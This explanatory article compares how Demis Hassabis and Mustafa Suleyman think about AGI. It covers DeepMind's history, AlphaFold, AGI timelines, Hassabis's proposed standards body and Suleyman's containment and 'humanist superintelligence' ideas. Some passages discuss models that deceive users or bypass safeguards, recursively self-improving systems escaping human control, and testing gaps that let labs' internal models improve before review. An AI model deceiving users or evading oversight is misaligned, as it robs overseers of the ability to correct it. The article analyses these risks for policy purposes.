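# Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman on AGI: how two DeepMind founders came to differ

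## From one laboratory to two rival companies

Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, an artificial intelligence laboratory, in London in 2010 with the researcher Shane Legg. Google bought it in 2014. Hassabis stayed and is now chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Suleyman left and now runs Microsoft AI. Hassabis still wants to build artificial general intelligence and use it as a tool for science. Suleyman has come to reject the race towards it and argues for very capable systems that stay within limits and under human control.

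Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no settled definition. Reuters, in an August 2026 report carried by Euronext, described it as AI in which computers essentially become as smart as humans. Hassabis uses the term more exactly, for a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. In a 2025 essay, Suleyman used it for the point at which AI matches humans at all tasks. Superintelligence is AI that performs far beyond human level.

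Alignment means giving an AI system aims that do not lead it to harm people. Containment means securing and controlling the system so that it cannot act outside set limits, whatever its aims. In his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman also uses "containment" more broadly, to mean a society's ability to control a technology as a whole through law and treaties as well as engineering. A company could contain its own model in the narrow sense while the technology spread uncontrolled elsewhere.

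### DeepMind's founding and sale

The two men knew each other in north London long before they founded DeepMind, because Suleyman was a friend of Hassabis's younger brother. Their earlier careers had little in common. Hassabis had designed video games, run a games studio and then taken a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience at University College London, where he met Legg. Suleyman had helped start a telephone helpline for young Muslims, worked on human rights policy for the mayor of London and co-founded a consultancy that mediated disputes.

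Their plan for DeepMind was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. In an interview that the Stanford Graduate School of Business published in June 2026, Stanford's president, Jonathan Levin, quoted that slogan to Hassabis and asked how it was going. Hassabis answered that the broad arc had gone "unbelievably well, perhaps". He also called games the perfect proving ground for the laboratory's early algorithms.

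Hassabis was chief executive and set the direction of research. Suleyman ran the applied side, which after the sale included software for British hospitals and a project to cut the electricity Google used to cool its data centres. He also led much of the company's policy and ethics work, so he dealt most with outsiders who wanted to know what Google would do with the laboratory's work.

The hospital work shows why they asked. DeepMind could guarantee its promises about patient data only if it could hold Google to them. In 2017 Britain's data protection regulator found that the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had broken the law when it gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to test an app. DeepMind had told the public that it would not link patient data to Google's accounts or products. When Google announced in 2018 that it would absorb the team behind the app, critics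 called this a broken promise, and DeepMind replied that the hospitals still controlled the data.

That owner had paid around $650 million, according to the Reuters reporter Kenrick Cai. The sale gave DeepMind more money and computing power than a start-up could easily raise, and Hassabis continued to run it from London. As conditions, the founders asked for a ban on military use of their technology and a board to oversee its safety and ethics. *The Economist*'s magazine *1843* reported in 2019 that the two sides had signed an agreement before the sale that would give an ethics board control of any AGI DeepMind built.

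### The attempt to leave Google

The board met once, in 2015, according to a *New York Times* account published in December 2023. Elon Musk hosted the meeting at the headquarters of his rocket company, SpaceX, and Google's leaders were among the guests. Suleyman gave a talk called "The Pitchforkers Are Coming", in which he warned that the public would turn on Google if AI took people's jobs and said the company should be ready to share the wealth. Eric Schmidt, then Google's chairman, thought the worry was overblown, and Larry Page, its co-founder, expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed. Within months Musk was helping to found OpenAI as a rival to Google.

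It is hard to see how the board could have worked. An overseer needs some independence from what it oversees, and this board included Google's leaders and a man about to fund a competitor. Its members also had not agreed on what the danger was.

By then Hassabis and Suleyman had begun to look for a stronger guarantee. In 2015 Google reorganised itself into a holding company, Alphabet, with separate businesses beneath it. This gave DeepMind a chance to become one of those businesses, alongside Google. The change would have given DeepMind's management some independence from Google, but Alphabet would still have owned the whole company.

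Later proposals went further. Parmy Olson, who broke the story of the talks in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2021 and returned to it in her 2024 book *Supremacy*, described a plan to turn DeepMind into a company limited by guarantee, a British legal form common among charities that has members instead of shareholders. Alphabet would have kept funding DeepMind and received an exclusive licence to its technology, provided it did not use the technology for weapons or surveillance. In *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman calls the idea a "global interest company" and describes independent trustees who would sit above the ordinary directors.

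Both men wanted this. In Olson's account, they shared the view that no single corporation should control a technology as powerful as the one they were trying to build. Suleyman put more emphasis on public accountability, which fits his background and his job. It is fairly safe to infer from how Hassabis ran the laboratory that he was also attracted by the chance for a separate DeepMind to keep to long-term research with less pressure to serve Google's products.

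In 2017 DeepMind's leaders told senior staff about the plan at a retreat in Scotland. The *New York Times* reported that Google responded by raising the pay and share awards of the founders and their staff. After four more years of talks, Hassabis told employees on a video call in April 2021 that the negotiations were over, and that a review board of mostly senior Google executives would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work.

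The plan failed mainly because DeepMind had so little to bargain with. It lost £477 million in 2019 alone, and in the same year its parent wrote off a debt of £1.1 billion. A laboratory in that position could walk away only if someone else was willing to pay for it. Google, for its part, was being asked to keep funding research that mattered more to its business every year while giving up the right to decide what happened to the results. An exclusive licence was worth something, but ownership was worth more, and Google already had it. (Most of this history rests on unnamed insiders and on Suleyman's own telling, so the motives on Google's side are the least certain part.)

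Suleyman concluded that the effort had failed but the idea was sound. *The Coming Wave* includes new kinds of company among its ten steps towards containment, alongside regulation and international agreements. He set up his next firm as a public benefit corporation, an American legal form that lets directors weigh a stated social purpose against profit.

Hassabis has said less about it, and his decision to stay is a better guide to his views. In 2023, after OpenAI's ChatGPT had surprised Google, the company merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its Californian AI group, and as Cai recounts, Hassabis became chief executive of the combined unit. The merger gave him far more computing power and influence, and tied the laboratory more closely to Google's products than ever. He seems to have decided that he could achieve more by working inside Google than any charter could by constraining it from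 outside.

The military clause is a fair test of that bet. Google publicly promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, then dropped the promise in February 2025. Hassabis co-signed the blog post announcing the change, which argued that democracies should lead in AI. Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that Google agreed in April 2026 to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter of protest. An independent DeepMind with the licence terms Olson described could have refused, but it might also have run out of money years earlier. Nolan also lists Microsoft, Suleyman's present employer, among the companies that signed similar deals.

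### Suleyman's departure and the move to Microsoft

Bloomberg reported in August 2019 that DeepMind had placed Suleyman on leave, which the company described as time out after ten hectic years. He moved to a policy post at Google that December. In January 2021, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that DeepMind had removed most of his management duties in 2019 after staff complained of bullying. Suleyman apologised and said he had driven people too hard.

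Suleyman left Google in 2022 and founded Inflection AI with the investor Reid Hoffman and Karén Simonyan, a former DeepMind researcher. Inflection built a chatbot called Pi, meant to be a supportive companion more than a search tool, and raised $1.3 billion in 2023 from Microsoft, the chipmaker Nvidia and others. In March 2024 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, hired Suleyman to run the company's consumer AI. Simonyan and most of the staff went with him, and Microsoft paid Inflection about $650 million, according to press reports, largely for a licence to its models. Neowin's *Microsoft reshuffles Copilot leadership as it doubles down on its superintelligence mission* places Suleyman's hiring at the start of two years of reorganisation.

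Britain's competition regulator decided that the arrangement amounted to a merger and cleared it. Suleyman had now founded two AI companies and both times ended up working at a technology giant. Training the most capable models costs so much that a small firm needs a very rich backer, even if its charter includes a public purpose.

### Their posts since 2026

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind. He became its chair and took the new title of chief scientist of Alphabet, and he still leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Nobody now holds the title of chief executive at the laboratory. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then its chief technology officer, runs it as a senior vice-president and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

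*The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) reproduces both men's notes to staff, which give the official reasons. Hassabis wrote that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted to be free of day-to-day operations so that he had time to influence what was coming. He also intended to do more at Isomorphic, because he considers human health the most important use of AI. Pichai wrote that they had long been discussing such a role, and that Hassabis was already spending much of his time on work outside the company.

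Some of the reporting agrees with this. In *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, Albergotti (2026) reports that two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking said nobody had pushed him out and he had found little satisfaction in being a technology executive. The Information played down the news, on the grounds that Kavukcuoglu was already running the laboratory day to day.

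Other reports describe a loss of power. Gemini 3.5 Pro, intended as Google's next leading model, had missed three release deadlines, and three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the company had neglected coding ability. *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026) reported that Sergey Brin, Google's other co-founder, had urged staff in April to move faster. The Israeli business paper Calcalist, drawing on Reuters reporting, wrote that Hassabis had resisted some efforts to earn more revenue, though his allies deny that he neglected the business. It added that some DeepMind leaders had lost influence from 2025 as Kavukcuoglu, backed by Brin according to one source, became central to decisions about Gemini. OODA Loop's *Google's AI shake-up boosts Brin as DeepMind's Hassabis steps aside* summarises a press account, based on a dozen sources, of control moving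 from London to California.

Everyone agrees that Kavukcuoglu had been taking over Gemini for about a year. People close to Hassabis describe this as delegation, while some of the engineers describe it as a loss of power, and it could well have been both. Google disputes that power has moved to California and told Nolan that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. But DeepMind, which once tried to become a separate company, no longer has its own chief executive, and one engineer called this a "small step" in a longer trend.

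Suleyman's job had changed in the opposite direction five months earlier, when he shifted his focus from products to models. On 17 March 2026 Microsoft merged the consumer and business versions of Copilot, its AI assistant, under Jacob Andreou. Reuters' *Microsoft rejigs Copilot teams, freeing up AI chief for superintelligence push* (2026) presented the change as freeing Suleyman to work on superintelligence. He remains chief executive of Microsoft AI and still helps to steer Copilot, but Andreou reports to Nadella.

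The memos by Nadella and Suleyman in *Announcing Copilot leadership update* set out what Microsoft expects of Suleyman. He promised to deliver world-class models over the next five years, including versions tuned for business customers, and to lower the cost of running AI across the company. Nadella also wanted research breakthroughs, and he wanted human control kept "at the center" of the work.

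## Hassabis: build AGI and use it for science

Hassabis measures AGI against the whole range of the human mind. He explains why in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with the Google executive James Manyika. The human brain is the only known proof that general intelligence is possible, and minds that evolved for hunting and gathering went on to invent the scientific method and build telescopes and computers. He argues that until a machine can match everything human brains have done, nobody can be sure it is fully general.

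He also has a theoretical reason. Alan Turing described an idealised computer, now called a Turing machine, that could run any algorithm given unlimited time and memory. Hassabis thinks of the brain as an approximate Turing machine, so in principle it could learn anything computable. Every real system has limited time, memory and data, so it has to specialise to some degree. By "general" he means that a system can learn almost anything, even if it isn't equally good at everything.

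Hassabis sets a high bar for AGI. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes his proposed "Einstein test", in which a system trained only on what people knew up to 1911 would have to work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Hassabis told Manyika that he would want several examples of invention at that level, such as a new game as elegant as Go, and then a thorough search for weak spots.

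Hardly anyone could pass the Einstein test. In Hassabis's definition, the "human mind" means the best human performance in every field at once, so a system that reached that level would outperform every individual person. Some people would already call that superintelligence. This strict definition explains why DeepMind has been slower than some others to announce that AGI is here. In September 2026 Legg told the *Financial Times* that it was premature to say AGI had arrived, as Constantin (2026) recounts in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*.

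### Why science needs it

Hassabis starts from the idea that some scientific problems matter far more than others. He pictures knowledge as a tree in which a few "root node" problems, once solved, open up new branches of research. The structure of proteins was one such problem, and he puts fusion energy and the design of new materials in the same class.

Many of these problems are hard because the number of possible answers is so large. An average protein could in theory fold into about 10³⁰⁰ shapes, and a computer that tried them one by one would need longer than the age of the universe. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a world champion in 2016, first learned which moves were plausible and then searched only among those. Hassabis suspects that the same approach will work across much of nature, because things that have survived long, from cells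 to the orbits of planets, tend to have a regular structure that a neural network can learn.

Hassabis looks for three conditions before he takes on a problem with current methods. The problem has to involve searching a huge space of possibilities. It has to come with enough data, or a good enough simulator, for a system to learn what that space looks like. And it has to have a clear quantity to maximise or minimise, such as the score in a game or the energy of a molecule.

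### AlphaFold

AlphaFold meets all three. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what it does. Biologists could read the order of the amino acids fairly easily, but finding the shape of a single protein could take years and expensive equipment. For fifty years they had looked for a way to predict the shape from the order of the amino acids.

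In thirty to forty years of such work they had determined about 150,000 structures, which Hassabis describes as just about enough to train on. AlphaFold 2, the 2020 version, also compares a protein's sequence with related sequences from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. The network combines many such clues to predict the coordinates of the protein's atoms, and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is.

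The main evidence of AlphaFold's accuracy comes from CASP, a competition in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100, and the organisers treated a score of about 90 as comparable to experimental accuracy. Its median on the hardest group of proteins was 87. These results are much stronger evidence than a company's test of its own product because no team could see the answers in advance.

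DeepMind then spent about a year predicting the structures of all 200 million known proteins, and released the predictions for free with the European Bioinformatics Institute. By late 2025, more than three million researchers had used AlphaFold, according to the company. One group at Oxford used it to clarify the structure of a malaria protein they wanted to target with a vaccine. For this work, Hassabis and his DeepMind colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with the American biochemist David Baker.

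AlphaFold has clearly changed how biologists work, but its effect on patients is mostly still to come. Researchers have to confirm important predicted structures by experiment, and a structure is only an early step towards a medicine. Isomorphic Labs, which Hassabis set up in 2021 to turn this research into drugs, raised $2.1 billion in May 2026. It planned to apply for its first human trial by the end of the year, according to the Shanghai news site 澎湃新闻 in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026).

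AlphaFold predicts the structures of biological molecules and can do nothing else. People chose the problem, collected the data over decades and decided what would count as a good answer. Someone could accept everything Hassabis says about AlphaFold and still conclude that the world needs more systems like it and does not need AGI.

The best case for building AGI rests on the limits of systems like AlphaFold, each of which DeepMind has to build separately with a team of specialists. Hassabis expects the biggest advances of the next ten to twenty years to come from connections between fields, and a program limited to proteins will not find those. Some of the questions he cares about most, such as what time and gravity are, also fail his third condition, because nobody can specify how to score an answer. He considers asking the right question the hardest part of science. A general system could,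 in principle, choose the question as well as search for the answer.

That argument is reasonable, but AlphaFold's success does little to test it. AlphaFold shows that AI can search extremely well once people have set up the problem. It doesn't show whether a machine can also set up the problem, an ability Hassabis himself named as one of the main things AI systems lacked.

### What is missing, and his dates for AGI

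In the conversation with Manyika, published in early 2026, Hassabis did not think that current systems were close to AGI. They lacked what he called true creativity, because they could solve a difficult problem but could not come up with a conjecture as deep as the Riemann hypothesis. They were also inconsistent. The same model could solve Mathematical Olympiad problems and then fail at elementary mathematics when someone worded the question differently. Models also stopped learning once their training ended, and they had problems with memory and reasoning. At a summit in India in February 2026, he also said that models could plan over short periods but not over years, as people do.

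Hassabis did not know whether larger versions of existing models would close these gaps. He would not have been surprised if AGI still needed a few breakthroughs as important as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. DeepMind therefore works on both larger models and new methods.

His list soon became outdated, and so did his forecasts for AGI. He long held that AGI was at least five to ten years away, as 程 (2026) recalls in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, and he still gave that range in spring 2025. At Davos in January 2026, he put the chance of AGI by the end of the decade at 50%. In April, according to 澎湃新闻, he thought it very likely within five years and named computing power as the biggest bottleneck. At Stanford in June, he narrowed this to three to five years. Particle.news' *DeepMind Chief Says AGI Could Arrive Around 2030 and Urges Rapid Preparation* summarises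 the same talk as "around 2030 plus or minus a year". In his July essay, he wrote that AGI was "probably only a few short years away".

Then, in a *Wall Street Journal* profile published in October 2026, he said two to three years, which means 2028 or 2029. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he added.

Five to ten years from 2025 would have meant 2030 to 2035. The early end of his range is now about two years earlier and the late end about six years earlier, so he has mostly stopped believing in the slow scenarios.

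He has explained this only in part. Hunt (2026), in *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years*, calls it an open question which technical advance persuaded him. Hassabis came closest to an answer at Stanford, where he said that AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, had become really useful in 2026 and had made the next engineering steps clearer. His forecasts deserve some weight because he sees unreleased models, though he also works for a company that benefits from high expectations of AI. It counts in his favour that he was long one of the more cautious laboratory leaders. Kanchwala points out that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, was already predicting in January 2025 that something similar would arrive within two to three years.

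Hassabis told Manyika that scientists should think of AI as a tool "for the next decade or so", and that hypotheses would keep coming from human experts. That is hard to reconcile with the October date, because a system that passed the Einstein test would produce its own hypotheses. If AGI by his definition arrives in 2028 or 2029, AI will stop being only a tool in two or three years. He has probably changed his mind, as many people in the field did in 2026. Still, much of the appeal of "AI as a tool for science" comes from the idea that a human scientist is in charge, and on his new dates that may not be true for long.

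### Radical abundance

Hassabis expects AGI to lead to what he calls "radical abundance". If AGI can solve the root node problems in energy and materials, energy and goods become cheap, and resource shortages no longer hold back human progress. He expects the change to be perhaps ten times as large and ten times as fast as the Industrial Revolution, or roughly a century of change in ten years.

He thinks most people will notice the benefits first in their health. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that curing cancer would involve hard things but no impossible ones, as far as he could see. He also hopes to work with an AGI and some great human scientists on the next level of physics. In June 2025 he made his most extravagant prediction, that people would travel to the stars and colonise the galaxy, "beginning in 2030", as Wilkins (2025) reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize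 the Galaxy"*.

The date is not worth taking seriously. A better objection to the idea is that science is only one of the limits on progress. Drug trials take years because researchers have to wait to see how patients fare. A new type of power station needs land, permits and builders. AGI might shorten some of this, but making discoveries ten times faster would not speed up their delivery to people by as much.

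Hassabis also accepts that abundance would not automatically be shared. He writes that a "post-scarcity world" would need new economic models, and that technologists should not be the only people to design them. He has said little so far about what those models would be.

### The risks and the July 2026 proposal

Hassabis mainly worries that people will misuse AI or lose control of it. He described both dangers in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay he published on his website on 14 July 2026. He wrote that misuse of the most capable models already created problems for cybersecurity, and that nuclear and biological threats might soon follow. He saw loss of control as further off, arising from "recursively self-improving" systems, which help to design their own successors. Each generation would speed up work on the next, and people might find it harder to follow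 what is happening.

Hassabis is confident that people can solve the technical side of this if they give themselves enough time, but he wrote that they are not currently doing so. A French report on his work, *Google DeepMind lance Institut DeepMind* (2026), attributes to him the view that the probability of disaster is "non-zero", which is consistent with almost any level of worry. He was more specific in Dublin in October. According to a report that Kanchwala cites, he warned there of a serious security incident within about two years unless companies and governments raised their standards.

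In the essay, Hassabis proposes a new American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. The industry funds FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

The AI version would likewise get most of its money from the industry, because it would need to hire first-rate researchers and pay for large amounts of computing power. Independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI would sit on its board, and the federal government would oversee it. It would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on tests that bear on national security.

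The body would test only frontier models, meaning those that scored above a threshold on benchmarks it updated regularly. The rule would apply to these models whichever country they came from and whether or not their developers let others download them. Start-ups and universities with weaker models would be exempt. Any organisation that built a frontier model would count as a "Frontier Lab", and the body would encourage it to publish technical details, vet key staff and fund safety research adequately.

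At first, laboratories would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biology and other dangerous fields. They would also look for signs that a model was deceiving its users or trying to bypass its safeguards, and check that people could read its reasoning. The body might revise the tests every three months. Laboratories would help write the early tests, but the body should later develop secret ones so that companies could not train their models to pass them.

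Once the process had been shown to work, it would become mandatory, and a frontier model that failed could not be sold in the United States. Labs would also have to work with the body on serious faults found after release. If the danger were great enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among all the labs.

Hassabis hoped to have the standards body running before the end of the year and called the signals from the Trump administration "very positive", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He had also discussed it with European officials and rival laboratories, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026). Peers, in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*, lists OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella, to whom Suleyman reports,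 among those who praised the proposal.

The proposal is more detailed than most from the heads of AI companies, and the compulsory stage would give it real force. The voluntary stage is much weaker. FINRA works largely because brokers who deal with the public have to join and it can fine them or ban them from the business. A laboratory that disliked a voluntary review could refuse to take part. "Up to 30 days" is also a maximum, so a company could hand over its model the day before release and still comply.

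A larger gap concerns loss of control. The review starts when a company wants to release a model, but the company can use the model to speed up its own research for months before that, or never release it. The self-improving systems that worry Hassabis would do their most important work inside the company, before the body had tested them. His provision for a slowdown might help, but he does not explain how the body would know when to call for one.

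In October he told the *Wall Street Journal* that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation", and argued against making rules for a technology that people do not yet understand. This seems to contradict the July essay, which ends in a legal requirement. Most likely, he objects to detailed laws that go out of date and prefers technical tests that experts can change every few months. The distinction is sensible, but it gives a lot of power to whoever writes the tests, and the laboratories would help write them at the start.

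### The DeepMind Institute and the British statement

Since stepping down as chief executive, Hassabis has spent more time on questions like these. On 16 September 2026 he, Legg and Manyika launched the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI and its effects on society. Legg is its managing editor. *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026) describes the institute as a forum for researchers inside and outside Google, and quotes the founders' warning that contributors "will not always agree".

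The first essays on the DeepMind Institute's website address some of the questions Hassabis had left open in July. Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas assess eleven policies for dealing with economic disruption. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan argue that developers should keep the written reasoning of AI models readable, so that people can check it for deception. The three directors wrote in their launch essay that current systems still failed at some basic tasks, but that they expected those gaps to close soon.

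The institute says its essays are not Google's official view, but all three directors are senior figures at Google or its parent company. The institute is a place to discuss the risks and has no authority over what Google builds, so it would be a poor substitute for the standards body.

Hassabis also backed a government initiative that autumn. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and that humans must always keep control of it. He had spoken to both Hassabis and Amodei two days earlier. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four principles that Burnham wants other countries to adopt. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts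 should check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

Hassabis shared the statement on X within hours, when it was already 1 December in Beijing. 凤凰网科技's *伯纳姆警告AI或逼近自我进化临界点，划红线称人类必须掌控AI* (2026) reports that he called human oversight and adaptable safety standards essential as AI speeds up, and looked forward to working with governments on the right balance between potential and risk. He had made the same point about balance in October, according to The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026). Burnham's call for independent checks fits well with the July proposal. But Burnham's principles do not yet bind any company, so Hassabis gave up little by supporting them.

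### Warning of a race while running in it

Critics can fairly point out that Hassabis warns of a dangerous race while competing in it. In the July essay he described AI companies and countries as "locked in an extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race", in which progress was outpacing people's understanding of the technology. When he wrote that, he was chief executive of Google DeepMind, which was trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic.

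He replies that no single laboratory can stop the race. He writes of what "we" are failing to do "as a field and as a wider society", and he wants a body that could slow all the leading laboratories together. When the *Wall Street Journal* asked about winning, he defined it as helping humanity to bring AGI into the world safely and for everyone's benefit. In 2025 he told the *Guardian* that, if it had been up to him, he would have kept AI in the laboratory for longer and built more systems like AlphaFold.

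This argument has considerable merit. If DeepMind had stopped work in July, its rivals would have carried on, and Hassabis would have had less influence over them. But the head of every leading laboratory can make the same argument, and if they all do, the race continues even though they all regret it. His proposal is the best evidence of his sincerity, because a body that could keep a dangerous model off the American market could also block Google's Gemini. Until the body has that power, though, Google can support the plan and keep racing.

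## Suleyman: powerful AI within limits

Suleyman doubts that anyone yet knows how to keep control of a machine much smarter than people. He set out the historical side of this worry in *The Coming Wave*, written with Michael Bhaskar and published in September 2023, while he was running Inflection. An early chapter is titled "Containment Is Not Possible" and a later one "Containment Must Be Possible", and he holds both views.

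### The containment problem

*The Coming Wave* begins with how technologies spread. A useful invention gets cheaper and easier to use, more people get hold of it, and some use it in ways its inventors never planned. Rulers who tried to stop this mostly failed. The Ottoman Empire restricted printing in Arabic script for more than two centuries, but the presses eventually spread there too.

Nuclear weapons are the main exception, since only nine countries have them after eighty years. Suleyman credits treaties for this, but also the enormous cost and difficulty of building a bomb. He considers this only a partial success, because there have been many accidents and near misses.

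He expects AI and synthetic biology (the engineering of living things) to be harder to contain because they improve very quickly, have both peaceful and military uses, and let a small group do great harm. AI can also increasingly act without human direction. Meanwhile, countries fear falling behind their rivals, companies want profits, and researchers want to publish and be first.

Suleyman doesn't think societies should stop developing new technology. He thinks ageing societies with a warming climate need it, and he expects a society that gave it up to stagnate. But if dangerous tools spread freely, someone may use them to cause a catastrophe. A government could try to prevent that by watching everyone all the time, which he considers a disaster of its own. He calls the way between these outcomes the "narrow path". His ten steps for staying on it include outside audits, treaties, new kinds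 of company and far more safety research. He would also use choke points, such as the handful of companies that can make advanced chips, to buy time.

The book's history is more convincing than its remedy. The claim that containment must be possible expresses a need, and the book offers few cases of containment working. Nuclear weapons are a limited precedent, because enriching uranium takes large plants that inspectors can find, while anyone who obtains a trained AI model can copy it as easily as any other file. But training a frontier model takes huge data centres full of specialised chips, so using choke points is probably the most practical of his ten steps.

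### The argument for humanist superintelligence

The book was mostly about what societies should do, while *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) is about what a single laboratory should build. Suleyman published the essay on 6 November 2025, when he announced Microsoft's new MAI Superintelligence Team.

He starts from the idea that a superintelligence would be able to learn how to learn, so it would probably keep improving long after it passed human level. Its developers would have to keep containing and aligning it for as long as it existed, and methods that worked on one version might fail on a cleverer one.

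Everyone else would have to keep control of their systems too. Suleyman's list includes commercial laboratories, start-ups, governments, criminals and amateurs working in their garages. To illustrate how demanding this is, suppose a hundred organisations each had a 99% chance of keeping control of their system for a year. If those chances were independent, the probability that all hundred would succeed would be about 37%, and over ten years it would be close to zero.

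He then writes that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he has met has a reassuring answer to this, and he invites readers to prove him wrong. Their lack of a reassuring answer makes it hard to justify building such a system first and working out the safety later, though it doesn't prove that control is impossible.

So Suleyman proposes building AI that is easier to control. He uses the term humanist superintelligence (HSI) for very capable AI that serves people, tends to focus on specific domains and has limited autonomy. A system that diagnoses diseases does not need to be able to run a company or design its own successor. Its developers can test it on the tasks it will face, and if a person has to approve each important step, a mistake is less likely to spread. Suleyman claims only that domain-specific systems would pose "less severe" alignment and containment problems.

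Suleyman rejects the idea of a race to AGI and says he is not interested in superintelligence as "a mountain for its own sake". In a podcast interview soon after the essay, he said a superintelligence without limits would be so hard to contain or align that it should be an "anti-goal", something developers deliberately avoid.

Suleyman wants AI to advance quickly, though the essay puts avoiding harm first and acceleration second. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, asked him about David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI adviser, who wanted faster development and less regulation. Suleyman replied that Sacks was "totally right" about accelerating, and that developers should go as fast as they could without letting AI harm people.

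Suleyman's goals are also ambitious. He expects "medical superintelligence" within a few years, with expert diagnosis available everywhere. He wants AI to help design better batteries, new materials and fusion power, and predicts cheap and abundant renewable energy before 2040. He also wants everyone who would like an AI companion to have one that helps them learn, work and cope with daily life.

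The companion doesn't fit the rest of the plan. To help both a student with chemistry and a worried parent, it has to be able to discuss almost anything. To "get things done", as Suleyman puts it, it also needs some freedom to act. HSI therefore seems to cover two quite different products: specialist systems for fields such as medicine, and a general assistant with restrictions on what it may do. His argument that narrow systems are easier to contain supports the first but gives little support to the second. He writes only that his systems "tend towards" the domain-specific, which allows for a general companion, but the companion's safety then depends mainly on its limited autonomy.

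One writer on the forum LessWrong dislikes the companion for another reason, comparing a "subordinate, controllable" companion to a slave in a post that shares the essay's title, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*. Suleyman would reply that a machine without consciousness cannot be a slave.

### Microsoft's freedom to build

For most of his first two years at Microsoft, Suleyman could not have joined a race to AGI even if he had wanted to. Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI, and as Goldman and Kahn explain, their contract barred Microsoft from pursuing its own AGI research. It also capped the computation Microsoft could use to train a model. Suleyman called this "a big limitation" for a company of that size.

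A new agreement in late October 2025 removed the ban, and Microsoft formed its superintelligence team within two weeks. Karén Simonyan, who had come with Suleyman from Inflection, became the team's chief scientist. Microsoft had already hired several of its researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The company kept early access to OpenAI's best models, so it could keep selling them while Suleyman built his own.

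Microsoft gave up nothing by rejecting the race while the contract was in force. Suleyman announced limits in the essay just as they began to have a practical effect, which counts in his favour. But his laboratory was also starting years behind OpenAI and Google, which gave it an obvious commercial reason to say it was building a different kind of AI. Goldman and Kahn describe the word "humanist" as a deliberate contrast with the technological goals of OpenAI and Meta.

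### MAI-DxO, the medical example

Suleyman's main evidence that domain-specific systems can be enough is a diagnostic tool called MAI-DxO. Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025). For each case, a doctor or AI system saw a short description of the patient, then chose which questions to ask and which tests to order. A separate AI model held the full case file and revealed a finding only when asked for it. The researchers compared the final diagnosis with the journal's and added up the cost of the consultations and tests.

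MAI-DxO has an existing general-purpose language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, another chooses tests, a third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth watches the cost, and a fifth checks the quality of the work. Nori and colleagues tried this with models from several companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and got their best results with OpenAI's o3.

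| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 20% | about $2,960 |
| o3 alone | 79% | about $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, balancing accuracy and cost | 80% | about $2,400 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, set for highest accuracy | 85.5% | about $7,200 |

The doctors were 21 generalists from Britain and the United States, and they attempted only the 56 most recent cases. The researchers did not let them use search engines, AI tools or other online medical sources. In practice, a family doctor who was unsure of a diagnosis would look things up, ask a colleague or refer the patient to a specialist. The gap between 20% and 80% is too large to come entirely from these rules, but it is little evidence of how MAI-DxO would compare with a good hospital team. All the patients in the cases were also seriously ill, so the study could not measure how often the system would wrongly diagnose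 a healthy person with a rare disease.

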